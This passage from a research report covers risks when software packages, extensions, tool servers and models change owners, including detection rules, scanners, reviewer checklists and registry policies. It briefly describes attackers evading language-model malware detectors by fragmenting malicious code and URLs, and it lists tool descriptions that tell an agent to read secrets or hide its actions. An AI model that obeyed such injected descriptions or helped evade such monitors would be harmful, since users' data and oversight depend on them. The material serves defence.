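Older phones complicate the sale of an app. With the version of the scheme introduced in Android 13, newer phones use the new key, while phones on Android 12 or earlier keep using the original one (Android's *APK signature scheme v3.1*). A buyer who wants to support those older phones needs the seller's key or continued help. A buyer who has the original key can keep using it to sign the app for every phone. There is then no chain linking an old key to a new one, and users can't tell from the signature that the app has a new owner.

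### The OpenAgenet proposal

OpenAgenet is a proposed system for registering agent services, skills, tool servers and other tools that agents use. Each has a permanent identifier and a *controller*, the party whose key authorises updates. A central service called the Root platform checks and publishes the updates.

*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a design published in November, sets out three steps for transferring ownership. The former controller authorises the transfer, the new controller confirms it, and the Root platform or a governance process verifies it and puts it into effect. Until then, the former controller keeps the authority to make updates. The new controller can't shorten the process by registering the same identifier again.

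The transfer record should contain the former controller's authorisation, the new controller's confirmation and the decision that made the transfer effective. It should also show when each *discovery node*, a server that agents search for tools, received the change. Xu wants records to distinguish proposed transfers from those the platform has approved and those that have reached the nodes. Otherwise, an agent might rely on a node that still lists the former controller.

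Xu's design separates permission to maintain a tool from control of it. An owner can let someone else run a service for a limited time without transferring it. If an owner loses their key, a governance process that others can audit should decide who gets control, and nobody should secretly bypass the missing signature.

The *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026) from June describes an earlier version of the design without the confirmation step. The current controller could name a successor who didn't have to sign anything, so a seller could have assigned an unwanted tool to someone who had never agreed to be responsible for it. A typing mistake could also have given control to an identifier whose key nobody held. The June version did deal with a seller who promises the same tool to two buyers, because the Root platform would accept only one of two competing changes.

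The three-step transfer is still mainly a plan. Xu calls it a design requirement where the software can't yet fully carry it out. Another chapter of the document still describes the June rule for ordinary updates, in which the old controller signs and the new one takes over once the update succeeds. The system also depends heavily on the Root platform, and Xu acknowledges that an attacker who compromised it could forge its proofs.

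### Consent and intent

The main objection to signed handovers is that they prove the old owner's consent but not the new owner's intentions. The founders of Essential Plugin sold their business willingly and would presumably have signed whatever the sale required. Event-stream's author would probably have signed too, since right9ctrl had been a helpful contributor. In both cases, users would have received a valid record of a transfer to someone who later attacked them.

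This is correct, but the record would still have given users the date of the transfer. Hostile buyers have often waited weeks or months before their first malicious release. With a public, signed record of each transfer, users or their software could have stopped automatic updates during that time, or at least read the next release more carefully. The records would also give researchers the list of transfers they now lack.

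A missing record can also be informative. If a project has always signed its handovers and a new key appears without a signed handover, theft becomes more likely, though the owner may only have lost the old key.

These benefits depend on the seller and buyer using the procedure. A hostile buyer can ask for the old keys as part of the sale and never announce a transfer. If the buyer acquires the company that holds the keys, there may be no transfer to sign, because the company on the record is still the owner.

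## How well do automatic rules catch hostile releases?

A sudden change in how a package's releases are published may be a warning, even though a signature can't show that an owner is honest. If every release has come from the same build workflow and the next one comes from a person's account, the user's software can detect the change and block the new release. Santos-Grueiro tested rules of this kind on about 2,000 ordinary npm packages and on 12 past attacks. In all 12 attacks, the attacker had stolen a maintainer's credentials, so the results apply more directly to credential theft than to hostile buyers.

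### The no-downgrade rule

In November 2025 pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, gained an optional setting called "no-downgrade". It ranks each release by the evidence that comes with it, with trusted publishing highest, provenance next, and releases that have neither last. pnpm refuses any release that ranks below the highest-ranked earlier release of the same package, and in version 10 a single refusal stops the whole installation.

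To measure how often the rule blocks installs, Santos-Grueiro used pnpm to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and of 997 recently updated ones. The rule blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). Most of these failures came from a dependency, so 34 releases caused all 92.

More than half of the failures came from *backports*, which are fixes that maintainers add to an older version for users who haven't moved to the newest one. In June 2023 the maintainers of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, fixed a security flaw in version 7.5.2 and published it with provenance. In July one of them added the fix to version 6 and published it by hand, without provenance, as 6.3.1. pnpm orders releases by date, so it compares 6.3.1 with 7.5.2 and refuses the security fix as a "possible package takeover" because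 it lacks provenance. Version 6.3.1 caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages.

A pnpm user asked for comparisons within each major version, which would let 6.3.1 through. A pnpm maintainer replied that someone with a stolen token can publish to any version line. The change would remove up to 59 of the 92 failures but also admit 3 of the 17 malicious releases that the rule catches.

Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public code repositories that had turned the rule on, and 994 of them exempt version 6.3.1 of semver. Exempting one reviewed version does little harm, but 290 repositories exempt whole packages, including any malicious version that appears later. Another installer with the same rule, aube, exempts 12 packages by default, and its *Trust policy downgrades* lists them without version numbers. One of them is eslint-config-prettier, which attackers hijacked in 2025. pnpm's rule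 flags all four malicious releases of that package.

A safer remedy is to skip the check for older releases. When Santos-Grueiro exempted releases more than 30 days old, none of the popular installations failed, and failures among the recently updated packages fell from 77 to 19. The rule would still have checked at least 16 of the 17 malicious releases it catches, because npm or PyPI removed them before they were 30 days old. But the cutoff has to be longer than any waiting period the user has set for new releases. In 157 of the 588 repositories that set both, the cutoff was not longer than the waiting period, so pnpm no longer checked a release by the time the project could install it.

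### What the rule catches

The 12 attacks took place between 2018 and 2026 and produced 41 malicious releases. The rule flags 17 of those releases, from five of the attacks. In those five, the package had published provenance or similar evidence before, so the rule could detect a release without it. The other packages had no such evidence before the attack.

Most packages are in the same position. Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers had hijacked since April 2023, only 289 (17.5%) had any such evidence before the attack. That share depends heavily on a few large campaigns, and the plausible range is 6.5% to 43.9%. The share should rise as more projects adopt trusted publishing, but pnpm will also block more legitimate releases.

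The attackers could also have avoided detection in 15 of the 17 cases. For 13 of these, provenance from the attacker's own repository would have been enough. For the other two, both axios releases, the attacker could have registered a new trusted publisher. The rule works mainly because attackers have had little reason to evade it so far.

Projects that improve their security can also trigger the rule. It flagged 60 harmless releases in the 90 days before and after the attacks, 56 of them from the Python package litellm. The package's maintainers had started publishing attestations after their own incident, then released versions without attestations.

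### Pins on the signer, key and publisher

An identity pin compares names instead of ranks. Santos-Grueiro tested separate pins on the signer in a release's Sigstore certificate, the signing key, and the publisher listed in the registry.

The signer pin raised far too many alarms. Of 165 packages with at least two signed releases, 125 (75.8%) triggered it at least once, mostly because the branch or tag in the certificate had changed. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced the share to 13.9%.

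Neither version of the signer pin caught any of the 41 malicious releases. The signer pin compares two releases only if both have a Sigstore signature, and none of the malicious releases had one. The key pin flagged one of the 41, but only because npm had replaced its own signing key.

The publisher pin also failed. Santos-Grueiro could identify the publishing account for 21 of the malicious npm releases, sometimes by inference. In all 21 cases the account had published the package before, so the releases passed the check.

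A sale might set off the publisher pin if the buyer publishes from a new account, but many ordinary changes set it off too. After filtering out repeated and registry-wide changes, Santos-Grueiro still had 321 alerts from 815 packages across five registries. In 131 of these alerts, one publishing account had replaced another. Some of these may have been changes of control, but the records don't show whether the new account belonged to a buyer, a colleague or the same person. Another 68 alerts came from npm packages that had switched from a personal account to trusted publishing, which makes them safer.

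### Cooldowns

A *cooldown* is a waiting period between a release's publication and its installation. It gives other people time to find any malware and the registry time to remove it, but it doesn't examine the release itself.

The simple cooldown rule did better than any other against stolen accounts. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown 40. The five that stayed online for more than a day were four releases of eslint-config-prettier and one of another package. The no-downgrade rule flags all five, so combining it with a one-day cooldown would have stopped all 41.

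The sample consists of well-documented attacks, which may also be the ones people noticed fastest. In the larger set of 4,229 malicious npm versions, 76% had a public security advisory within a day and 83% within a week. Advisories often appear after npm has removed a package, so the percentages removed within a day and within a week are probably higher.

Cooldowns also delay honest fixes, so users have to weigh the risk of a hostile release against the risk of going without a fix. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* gives one day as the default and suggests a week for users who want to wait longer. Santos-Grueiro points out that the default is not strict, because pnpm will install a release less than a day old if no older one fits the user's requirements. The waiting period is strict for users who set it themselves.

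Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has a cooldown setting that delays them, and projects usually set it to seven days. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found that 135 had adopted the cooldown in its first ten months. Where the reason was clear, it was nearly always security. More than half of the projects that adopted it purely for security did so after an automatic checker had warned them. Few projects set different delays for large and small updates, so the default matters a great deal.

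### The axios attack

The attack on axios in March 2026 shows how these rules work in a single case. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the account of axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as a company's founder invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, he saw a message that some software was out of date. The "update" gave the attackers control of his computer and access to the npm account. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* attributes the campaign to UNC1069, a North Korean group.

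At 00:21 UTC on 31 March the attackers released axios 1.14.1, and about 40 minutes later 0.30.4, for users of the older version line. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), 1.14.1 had the same code as 1.14.0. The attackers had only added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, which axios never used. The dependency's installation script downloaded a program for controlling the computer remotely and then deleted the evidence.

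The registry's public record contained two clues. Version 1.14.0 came from a GitHub workflow through trusted publishing, but 1.14.1 came directly from Saayman's account. The account's e-mail address had also changed from Gmail to Proton.

| Rule | axios 1.14.1 | axios 0.30.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No-downgrade, all earlier releases | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| No-downgrade, same version line only | Blocks it | Lets it through |
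| Publisher pin | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Publisher pin that also compares e-mail addresses | Flags it | Flags it |
| Strict one-day cooldown | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |

The older axios line was harder to protect because its maintainers still published by hand. Their own release, 0.30.3, had no provenance, so pnpm blocks it too. A user who responded by exempting all of axios would then have received 0.30.4.

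People noticed the attack within about 40 minutes and reported it on GitHub, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete some of the reports. Another maintainer had fewer rights than the hijacked account and had to ask npm for help. npm removed both versions after about three hours, so even a one-day cooldown protected users who hadn't heard about the attack.

pnpm's default settings would also have stopped the malware from running, because pnpm doesn't run a dependency's installation scripts unless the user has allowed them. That protection doesn't depend on who published the release, so it would work equally well against a buyer who used the same method.

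### When the attacker owns the package

The no-downgrade rule does not flag releases that a buyer publishes through the seller's account and workflow. The closest evidence is that the rule flagged none of the 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

The rule may even flag honest buyers more often than hostile ones. It misses a hostile buyer who leaves the package's workflow alone, but flags an honest one who publishes a single release by hand while rebuilding the workflow.

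Comparing e-mail addresses might catch sales better than thefts. A thief can leave the old address in place, but a buyer who keeps the seller's account will normally want its mail, including password resets. Across 1,181 sampled packages, the comparison raised only 17 alerts besides the two for axios and those the ordinary publisher pin already raised. Nobody seems to have tested it on sales, though, and it would miss the purchase of a whole company whose address stays the same.

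A cooldown starts when a release appears, and it helps only if someone finds the problem before it ends. The Essential Plugin backdoor was public for eight months before anyone raised the alarm, so a seven-day cooldown would have made no difference. Browser extensions have the same problem. *Time Is of the Essence* (Olsson, 2026) reports that malicious extensions routinely survive review for months or years.

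Olsson looks for extensions whose updates follow similar patterns over time. Groups that run many malicious extensions increasingly vary the code, domains and developer details, but they may still update them together. Looking for these patterns could help find a buyer who has collected several extensions, but it is less useful against someone who buys only one.

Users' complaints can also reveal that an extension has changed. In *You've Changed*, Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020) included purchased developer accounts among the threats they studied. They looked for Chrome extensions whose ratings had dropped suddenly after an update, and confirmed that 45 had turned malicious. By searching for similar code changes elsewhere, they found 143 malicious extensions, 64 of which were still in the store with almost 2.5 million users. The ratings check needed at least 50 written reviews,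 which only 2,256 extensions had, and it works only after users have noticed the harm.

### Scanning the code of an update

A hostile buyer with perfect credentials still has to put something harmful in a release, or at least code that can fetch it later. Scanners look for that code regardless of who published it.

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. Telling them apart is hard mainly because both kinds of package use the same functions. For example, build tools and backdoors both start other programs. One tool that flagged almost any sensitive function caught 98.7% of the malware but also flagged 6,234 of the harmless packages. The best tool, IntelGuard, gives a language model examples of known attacks to compare with the code. It caught 93.8% of the malware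 and flagged 108 harmless packages.

About 98% of IntelGuard's alarms were correct in a test where nearly half of the packages were malicious. Malware is much rarer on a real registry. *One Detector Fits All* reports a 37-day scan of 91,949 PyPI packages that found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or roughly one in 1,000. At that rate, only 6% of IntelGuard's alarms would be correct. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since popular packages tend to cause more false alarms than others.

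*One Detector Fits All* (2025) tunes its detector differently for two users. For PyPI's maintainers, it was set to flag only 0.1% of harmless packages, which produced about two false alarms a day. For a company that used 1,596 packages, the allowed false-alarm rate was 10%, yet the security team had only 1.24 false alarms a day to check. A scanner can therefore be much more sensitive when it covers fewer packages, which is a good reason to watch recently transferred ones more closely.

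Other tools examine only what has changed since the last version. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025) removed repeated code from each update and asked a language model whether the rest was malicious. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the method flagged all 209 malicious samples and only 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates. Of the malicious samples, 46 were real hijacked updates and the rest were altered copies of well-known packages.

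Wyss and colleagues compared this with RogueOne, a tool that traces how data moves through the old and new versions (Sofaer, David and colleagues, *RogueOne*, 2024). RogueOne caught 88.6% of the real malicious updates it could analyse and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the ordinary ones.

Eight false alarms in 2,000 is a very good result, but at that rate npm's roughly 674,300 monthly updates would produce about 2,700 false alarms to review each month, or 90 a day. In a survey cited in *CHASE* (2026), registry operators identified false alarms as a major obstacle to automatic scanning. Earlier tools were much worse. One flagged 539 of 2,288 updates, according to *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022), and its designers didn't check in detail whether any were malicious.

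Attackers can also adapt. Wyss and colleagues got malicious updates past GPT-4o by spreading the harmful steps through a large update and building suspicious web addresses from tiny pieces of text. Newer models would probably be harder to fool, but buyers can test their updates against the same models before publishing them.

Scanners designed for npm may also be weaker at detecting code that inserts malicious content into web pages, which is how purchased browser extensions do their damage. IntelGuard caught only 62.5% of the packages that did this, compared with 98.5% of those that sent data to an attacker.

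### How many alarms would be real?

The simplest rule is to flag every change of owner. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) reports that npm developers suggested treating any sudden change in a package's list of maintainers as a warning sign. Some commercial scanners already raise an alert when a package has a new publisher. The share of these alerts that involve a hostile release seems to be unknown, so the following example uses invented numbers.

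Suppose that 2 of every 100 changes of control are hostile. If a reviewer receives an alert for all 100, only 2% of the alerts will be real. If a second test, such as a scan of the next update, flags 80% of the hostile cases and 10% of the harmless ones, it will flag on average 1.6 of the 2 hostile cases and 9.8 of the 98 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real then rises to 1.6 out of 11.4, or about 14%.

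The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 changes of control, with a third test added. The third test is as accurate as the second, and its errors are independent of those of the other tests.

| Cases sent to a reviewer | Hostile (of 20) | Harmless (of 980) | Share that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change of control | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Those that the second test also flags | 16 | 98 | 14% |
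| Those that both later tests flag | about 13 | about 10 | 57% |

Each test makes the reviewer's work easier but lets more hostile owners through. With both tests, about 7 of the 20 get through. The third row is optimistic because real tests are unlikely to be independent. Two scanners that look for the same kinds of code will often make the same mistakes.

Reducing false alarms matters more here than catching a few more hostile owners. If the second test caught every hostile case but still flagged 10% of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 14% to 17%. If it still caught 80% of the hostile cases but flagged just 1% of the harmless ones, that share would rise to 62%.

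The method of Wyss and colleagues flagged only 0.4% of ordinary updates. If it worked as well on the first update after each change of control, a reviewer would see all 20 hostile cases and about 4 harmless ones. It would probably do worse, because the buyer may know about the scan and the first update may be harmless. The owners of LayerX's eight extensions waited up to 134 days before releasing a hostile version, so the scanner would have to keep checking a package's updates for months after the transfer. Each additional update could trigger another false alarm.

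## What should an auditor flag in an update?

An automatic rule can flag an update for review, but a person usually has to decide whether to install it. That person has the old and new files, some public records about the owner, and limited time. The procedure below is for updates that come after a known or suspected change of control.

1. Turn off automatic updates and keep the current version running. Anyone who installs first and reviews later has already given a hostile owner access. If the update fixes a serious security flaw, review it ahead of other work.
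2. Find the last version that the former owner published, and compare the update with that one. A comparison with the newest installed version misses whatever the new owner added earlier. Anyone who compared a later Essential Plugin release with version 2.6.7 would have found the backdoor in both and seen no change.
3. List what the artifact can reach, such as files, accounts, customer data or production systems. The list determines how much work the review deserves.
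4. Compare the publisher, signing key, contact address, domain registration, source repository and host with those of the old version. Differences may show who controls the artifact now.
5. Look for new permissions, requests for credentials, changed tool descriptions and anything that now starts by itself. These determine how much harm the new owner could do.
6. Read the full difference between the two versions, starting with code that uses the network, runs other code or handles passwords. Use the published files, because the script that extracted the XZ backdoor never appeared in the public repository.
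7. Run the update in an isolated environment with fake credentials and record its connections. The files don't include code that the program fetches while running. A quiet test proves little, since a backdoor may be waiting for a date or a command.
8. Install the update, ask for a second reviewer or block it, and write down why. The next reviewer will need the reasons.

### Ranking the signs

An auditor should give more weight to a sign that is much more common in hostile updates than in harmless ones. Suppose 2% of updates after a change of owner are hostile, and a new contact address accompanies 90% of the hostile ones and 50% of the harmless ones. Seeing a new address then raises the chance that the update is hostile from 2% to only about 3.5%. If hidden remote control appears in 30% of hostile updates and 0.1% of harmless ones, finding it raises the chance from 2% to 86%.

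Those figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The table's ranking, from strongest to weakest, is therefore a judgement based on known attacks and on how often honest developers do the same things.

| Sign | Why it matters | Innocent explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program fetches code and runs it | The owner can change its behaviour without another update | A documented add-on system | Block |
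| A tool description tells the agent to read secrets or hide its actions | The model may obey | Hardly any | Block |
| New outbound connections | They may carry users' data away | Crash reports or a new feature | Block if they carry private data or have no clear purpose; otherwise second reviewer |
| The changelog doesn't match the changes | Someone may be hiding something | Carelessness | Block if it omits new access or connections; otherwise note |
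| Newly obfuscated code | Nobody can review it properly | Compression to save space | Block until the publisher supplies readable source |
| Wider permissions or requests for new credentials | The owner can do more harm | A new feature | Second reviewer; block if no feature needs them |
| New automatic behaviour, such as an installation script | It can run before anyone uses the program | A necessary setup step | Second reviewer |
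| Unexplained changes to weights, templates or configuration | They can change a model's answers | Further training or a bug fix | Second reviewer |
| New signing key, source repository or host | A different party may control releases | A lost key or a routine move | Second reviewer |
| New publisher | A different party can release updates | A new colleague | Second reviewer if the artifact has broad access; otherwise note |
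| A marketplace listing | A stranger may soon take over | An ordinary sale | Note, and watch for a transfer |
| A release after a long silence | Someone may have taken over an abandoned project | The maintainer has returned | Note |
| New contact address or domain registration | Whoever holds the mailbox may be able to reset passwords | A new e-mail provider | Note |

A reviewer who blocks an update keeps the old version until the publisher gives an explanation the reviewer can check. Blocking an update isn't an accusation, and honest publishers can usually explain a new connection in a sentence and point to the code that uses it.

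Weak signs can add up, but a reviewer shouldn't count one event several times. A legitimate sale may change the publisher, contact address and repository in the same week, and together these changes are evidence of little more than the sale itself. If the new owner also asks for wider permissions, the reviewer has a separate reason for concern.

Permissions that don't fit a program's purpose are an especially useful warning sign. 7AI's *Threat Research Indicators & Rules* describes how a researcher became suspicious of MyColorPick, a browser extension for choosing colours, because it asked for permissions it didn't need. The researcher took the extension apart and, over three months, uncovered a family of extensions that worked as advertised while running code from a remote server.

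A changed host deserves a second reviewer rather than a block because most such moves are probably routine, as Kraishan judged for tool servers.

The table leaves out the developer's personal reputation because it is weak evidence of whether an update is safe. The developer of postmark-mcp used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, according to the security company Koi. A missing reputation is also weak evidence of a problem, because new developers join open-source projects all the time, as *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), the report of an industry meeting on software supply chains, points out.

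### What a reviewer could have seen in four cases

The next table applies the list to three real attacks and to the invented takeover of DentalAI's model name. It separates what a reviewer could have seen in time from what became visible only after the hostile version was released.

| Case | Before the hostile version | In the hostile version | Only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential Plugin | Sale listing (late 2024); new account (12 May 2025); new author's name in the files (14–16 May) | 8 August 2025: 191 new lines under a changelog about compatibility; a remote server could choose what to run | New domain registration (30 August); malicious code from the server (April 2026) |
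| QuickLens | Sale listing (11 October 2025); new owner and contact address (1 February 2026) | 17 February 2026: new permissions; rules that removed websites' protections; regular contact with a new server | The code that the server sent |
| postmark-mcp | A publisher unconnected with Postmark; 15 versions in about two days (from 15 September 2025) | 17 September 2025: one new line that copied every message to an outside address | Public malware record (26 September) |
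| Reused model name | A redirect to a new owner; no page for the old owner | No redirect; a different commit history; changed files | Any behaviour hidden in the weights |

For Essential Plugin, the new account would have justified a second reviewer in May. The August release contained several reasons to block it. Anchor Hosting reports that the release added an access point that anyone on the internet could use without logging in. The buyer registered the plugins' domain to a new name in Zurich three weeks after that release, so a reviewer who relied on domain records would have noticed the change of owner too late.

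The Hacker News (2026) reports that the contact on QuickLens's store page changed from the developer's Gmail address to a support address at an unrelated domain 16 days before the malicious update. According to Underhill's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware* (2026), the update asked for two permissions that gave the extension more control over web traffic. QuickLens, a tool for searching with Google Lens, had worked without either, so a reviewer could have blocked the update without knowing what the server would send.

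Koi's scanner flagged version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp because the package's behaviour had changed under the same owner. Companies should therefore apply the content checks to any update of an artifact with broad access, whoever owns it.

In the DentalAI case, the easiest fix is to switch to the model's new name before the takeover. If a pinned commit later goes missing, the developer should block the model until someone finds out why.

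The signs in the table are easier to spot in hindsight. In May 2025, a reviewer would have had to notice a new account on a plugin for countdown timers. Harmless updates can also show many of the same signs, and nobody has counted how many do.

### How accurate reviewers are

No one seems to have reliably measured how often people catch a hostile update from a new owner. The practitioners quoted in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* treated human review as the usual way to find malicious changes because they knew of no reliable automatic method, but they considered human review error-prone. A change that looks harmless by itself can become harmful in combination with another, which is a further reason to compare whole versions as well as read changes one at a time.

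*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI reviewers caught 85–91% of 1,088 planted bugs, but missed 17–24% of the bugs spread over many changes. The bugs were memory errors in C and C++ programs, so the rates may not hold for a browser extension that starts sending data to a new server.

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that only luck and manual review had stopped known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used projects. Their tool, Lily, runs the old and new versions of a program instead of reading their code. For ten minutes, it feeds the new version automatically varied inputs and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system. It reports a possible backdoor when an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the same input did not produce in the old one.

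| What Lily examined | Backdoored | Safe | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single changes | 13 | 432 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Whole releases | 50 | 50 | 83% | 4.3% |

Lily also reduced the code that a person had to read to fewer than a dozen lines, even when a release had changed millions of lines. If 2% of releases contained a backdoor, about 28% of the releases Lily flagged would actually have one. The test covered only 13 projects, and some of the backdoors were artificial. Because Lily looks for differences between versions, it cannot find a backdoor that the older version already contains. Its user needs to compare the update with the former owner's last version, as a human reviewer does.

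Only some automatic warnings are reliable enough to stop an update without human review. Kraishan checked 42 warnings of each type by hand and found that 93% of those about dependencies with no fixed version were correct, compared with 17% of those about command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands through a program's inputs. Kraishan recommends letting the first type stop a build automatically and confirming the second with further analysis before a person sees it. Even a correct warning usually points to careless code rather than a hostile owner.

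A second reviewer helps most if they work independently. If they see the first reviewer's conclusion before reading the code, they are likely to look in the same places. One person could read the changes while another runs the update and checks what it connects to, and an AI could serve as a third reviewer.

### Matching the review to the artifact's access

Few organisations can review every update this closely. Brandes offers a rule for deciding where stronger controls are necessary, which the paper calls the *custody envelope*. It starts with the access score from 0 to 3 described earlier, and then scores three controls on the same scale:

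- Identity measures how exactly the organisation knows which files it is getting.
- The ingress path is the route by which the artifact enters. It scores 0 if anyone can download it straight from the internet and 3 if it can enter only through a process with approval, scanning and records.
- Revocation capacity measures how well the organisation can find and remove the artifact. It scores 0 if nobody knows where the artifact is in use, and 3 if staff can quickly block it everywhere, replace exposed credentials and prove that they have done so.

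The organisation should accept the artifact directly only if each of these three scores is at least as high as the access score (in Brandes's notation, min(I, G, R) ≥ A).

| Artifact | Access (A) | Identity (I) | Path (G) | Revocation (R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor extension on a company computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Falls short by 1 |
| The same extension, with central approval and removal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
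| The same extension, after an update gives it production credentials | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Falls short by 1 |
| Tool server that can change a company's code | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Falls short by 2 |

Brandes scores the first and last artifacts this way, and the middle rows extend the first example. In the third row, the controls are as good as before, but the update has made them inadequate. An auditor should therefore rescore an artifact whenever its access grows, even if its owner hasn't changed.

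An organisation can use the same scale to decide how much review each update gets. For an access score of 0 or 1, an automatic scan and a short note may be enough. For a score of 2, one person should read every change from the previous version. For a score of 3, two people should review the changes, and the organisation should install the update on a few machines first.

The reasoning behind the lowest-score rule is sensible, because a company that pins an extension to exact files but has no list of the computers that use it will struggle to remove it after an attack. Oddly, though, with access at 2, a company that scores 3, 3 and 1 fails by the same margin as one that scores 1, 1 and 1, although the first is better protected against several attacks. Brandes acknowledges that the scores are only rough levels and that a 2 for identity isn't technically equivalent to a 2 for revocation.

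A more serious limit is that none of the four scores has to change when an artifact is sold, because the sale itself doesn't change the access or the controls. A buyer who also gets the signing keys can satisfy the highest identity score. The rule can limit a hostile owner's access and speed up removal, but reviewers still need the list of signs to recognise that the owner is hostile. The paper also leaves model behaviour to a separate check, so a backdoored model with excellent documentation would pass.

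Brandes also claims that organisations facing frequent audits tend to adopt the rule over time. It would count against this claim if such organisations routinely gave broad access to weakly controlled artifacts, with nothing in between to limit them. The common practice of installing software by downloading a script and running it at once seems to be a counterexample, but Brandes argues that it survives mainly where no one enforces any rules. To keep that argument from excusing every counterexample, Brandes wants researchers to rate how much auditing an organisation faces before they look at what it accepts.

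There is little evidence so far for this second claim. Working alone, Brandes scored six kinds of artifact, chosen because organisations treat them differently, and then tried the scheme on tool servers. Vendors sell gateways and catalogues for tool servers, as the rule predicts, but Brandes accepts that this doesn't show organisations have adopted them. A planned trial of 40 to 60 cases would test the scoring.

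Even a successful trial would show only what organisations do, not whether those that follow the rule suffer less damage. The advice to demand stronger controls for broader access rests on an older principle, that a program should have only the access it needs, and would still be good advice even if most organisations ignored it.

### How long to keep watching

A year of close review is a reasonable minimum for an artifact with an access score of 2. Someone should read every release during that year, since the first one may be harmless. Six months may be enough for artifacts with little access, since the buyers of Essential Plugin and LayerX's eight extensions all released hostile versions within five months of the transfer.

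The review shouldn't have an end date at the highest level of access. Jia Tan added the XZ backdoor 14 months after gaining the right to change the code directly, so a one-year review would have ended two months too soon. A patient attacker can also wait out any fixed period. But waiting costs a buyer money, which may be why most known buyers acted within months.

If reviewers read the code of each release, they can find malicious code before it activates, so a long dormant period like Essential Plugin's helps the attacker much less. But nobody can read model weights this way, and the operator of a hosted tool server can change its code at any time. For models and hosted tools, users therefore have to keep monitoring behaviour and connections for as long as they use them.

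The period should start again after another change of owner or a large increase in access.

### What to do after finding something

The user should first stop the artifact from running and block new installations. Before deleting anything, someone should save the installed files, logs and backups, because they may show when the attack began and what the attacker took. A hosted tool server leaves nothing to uninstall, so the user should disconnect it and cancel the login tokens it holds.

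The next step is to go back to the last version from before the change of control. The registry's repaired version may not be enough, since spam kept appearing on sites with Essential Plugin after the forced update. Backups can help show when the damage happened, as they did for Austin Ginder, and a clean copy from before then can replace a damaged file.

Users should change passwords and keys after the malware is removed, using a different, clean computer. Otherwise the attacker may capture the new ones too. It's safest to replace every credential the artifact could reach, because logs seldom show everything an attacker copied. For QuickLens, Underhill recommends resetting stored credentials and moving cryptocurrency to new wallets with new recovery phrases. Koi advises postmark-mcp's users to search their mail logs for the hidden recipient and replace any credentials sent by e-mail in that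 period.

The attack may also have left something outside the artifact. Google automatically disabled QuickLens in affected browsers, according to Underhill, but this could not remove a Windows program that a user had installed from the fake update. ShotBird's victims had the same problem. On one affected computer, monxresearch-sec recovered much of the second program from 115 fragments in a Windows log of executed commands. Removing only the extension would have left that computer compromised.

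An auditor should also search for other copies and related artifacts. Ginder checked every site he managed and found 12 plugins from the same owner. The Hacker News (2025) reports that postmark-mcp's developer maintained 31 other packages. Those packages weren't necessarily malicious, but a company that used any of them would have had good reason to check. For a model, the search must cover fine-tuned or merged copies and every place that mentions the old name. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names even in model cards, documentation and example notebooks.

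Finally, whoever finds the problem should report it to the registry and to a public malware database, with the exact versions. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public record for postmark-mcp, lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. The record appeared nine days after that version. Other companies' scanners could read it, which made it one of the few ways to reach people who still had the package installed.

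## What should registries do when control passes?

A registry can hold a release back from everyone, while an auditor protects one organisation at a time. The registry also often has a record of a transfer before any user hears of it. It has six main options, which it can combine.

| Option | Best argument | Main cost | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow transfers silently | Most are harmless, and easy handovers keep software maintained | A hostile buyer gets every user at once | Users |
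| Notify users | They can decide for themselves | People ignore frequent notices, and the registry misses some sales | Users and honest buyers |
| Require re-consent | A new owner gets only the access that users grant | People who never answer stop getting security fixes | Inattentive users |
| Hold and inspect the next release | It examines the code that would do the harm | Fixes arrive late, and reviews take money and time | The registry, and users waiting for a fix |
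| Vet the buyer | It can stop a hostile buyer before they get access | Checks are slow and say little about intentions | The registry and little-known buyers |
| Retire the name | Nobody inherits a reputation they didn't earn | Every user has to switch by hand | Users and sellers |

### How plugins change owners on WordPress.org

WordPress.org allowed silent transfers for years, discussed notices without introducing them, and began inspecting every release in 2026.

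*Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner* explains how this works on WordPress.org. If a plugin has fewer than 10,000 users, the owner adds the buyer as a *committer*, someone who can change the code, then selects the buyer from a list and clicks a button. For a larger or officially featured plugin, the owner has to e-mail the plugin team with a reason and the buyer's username. The team approves most requests, but may refuse or delay one if the plugin is critical to WordPress or the e-mail doesn't seem to come from the real owner.

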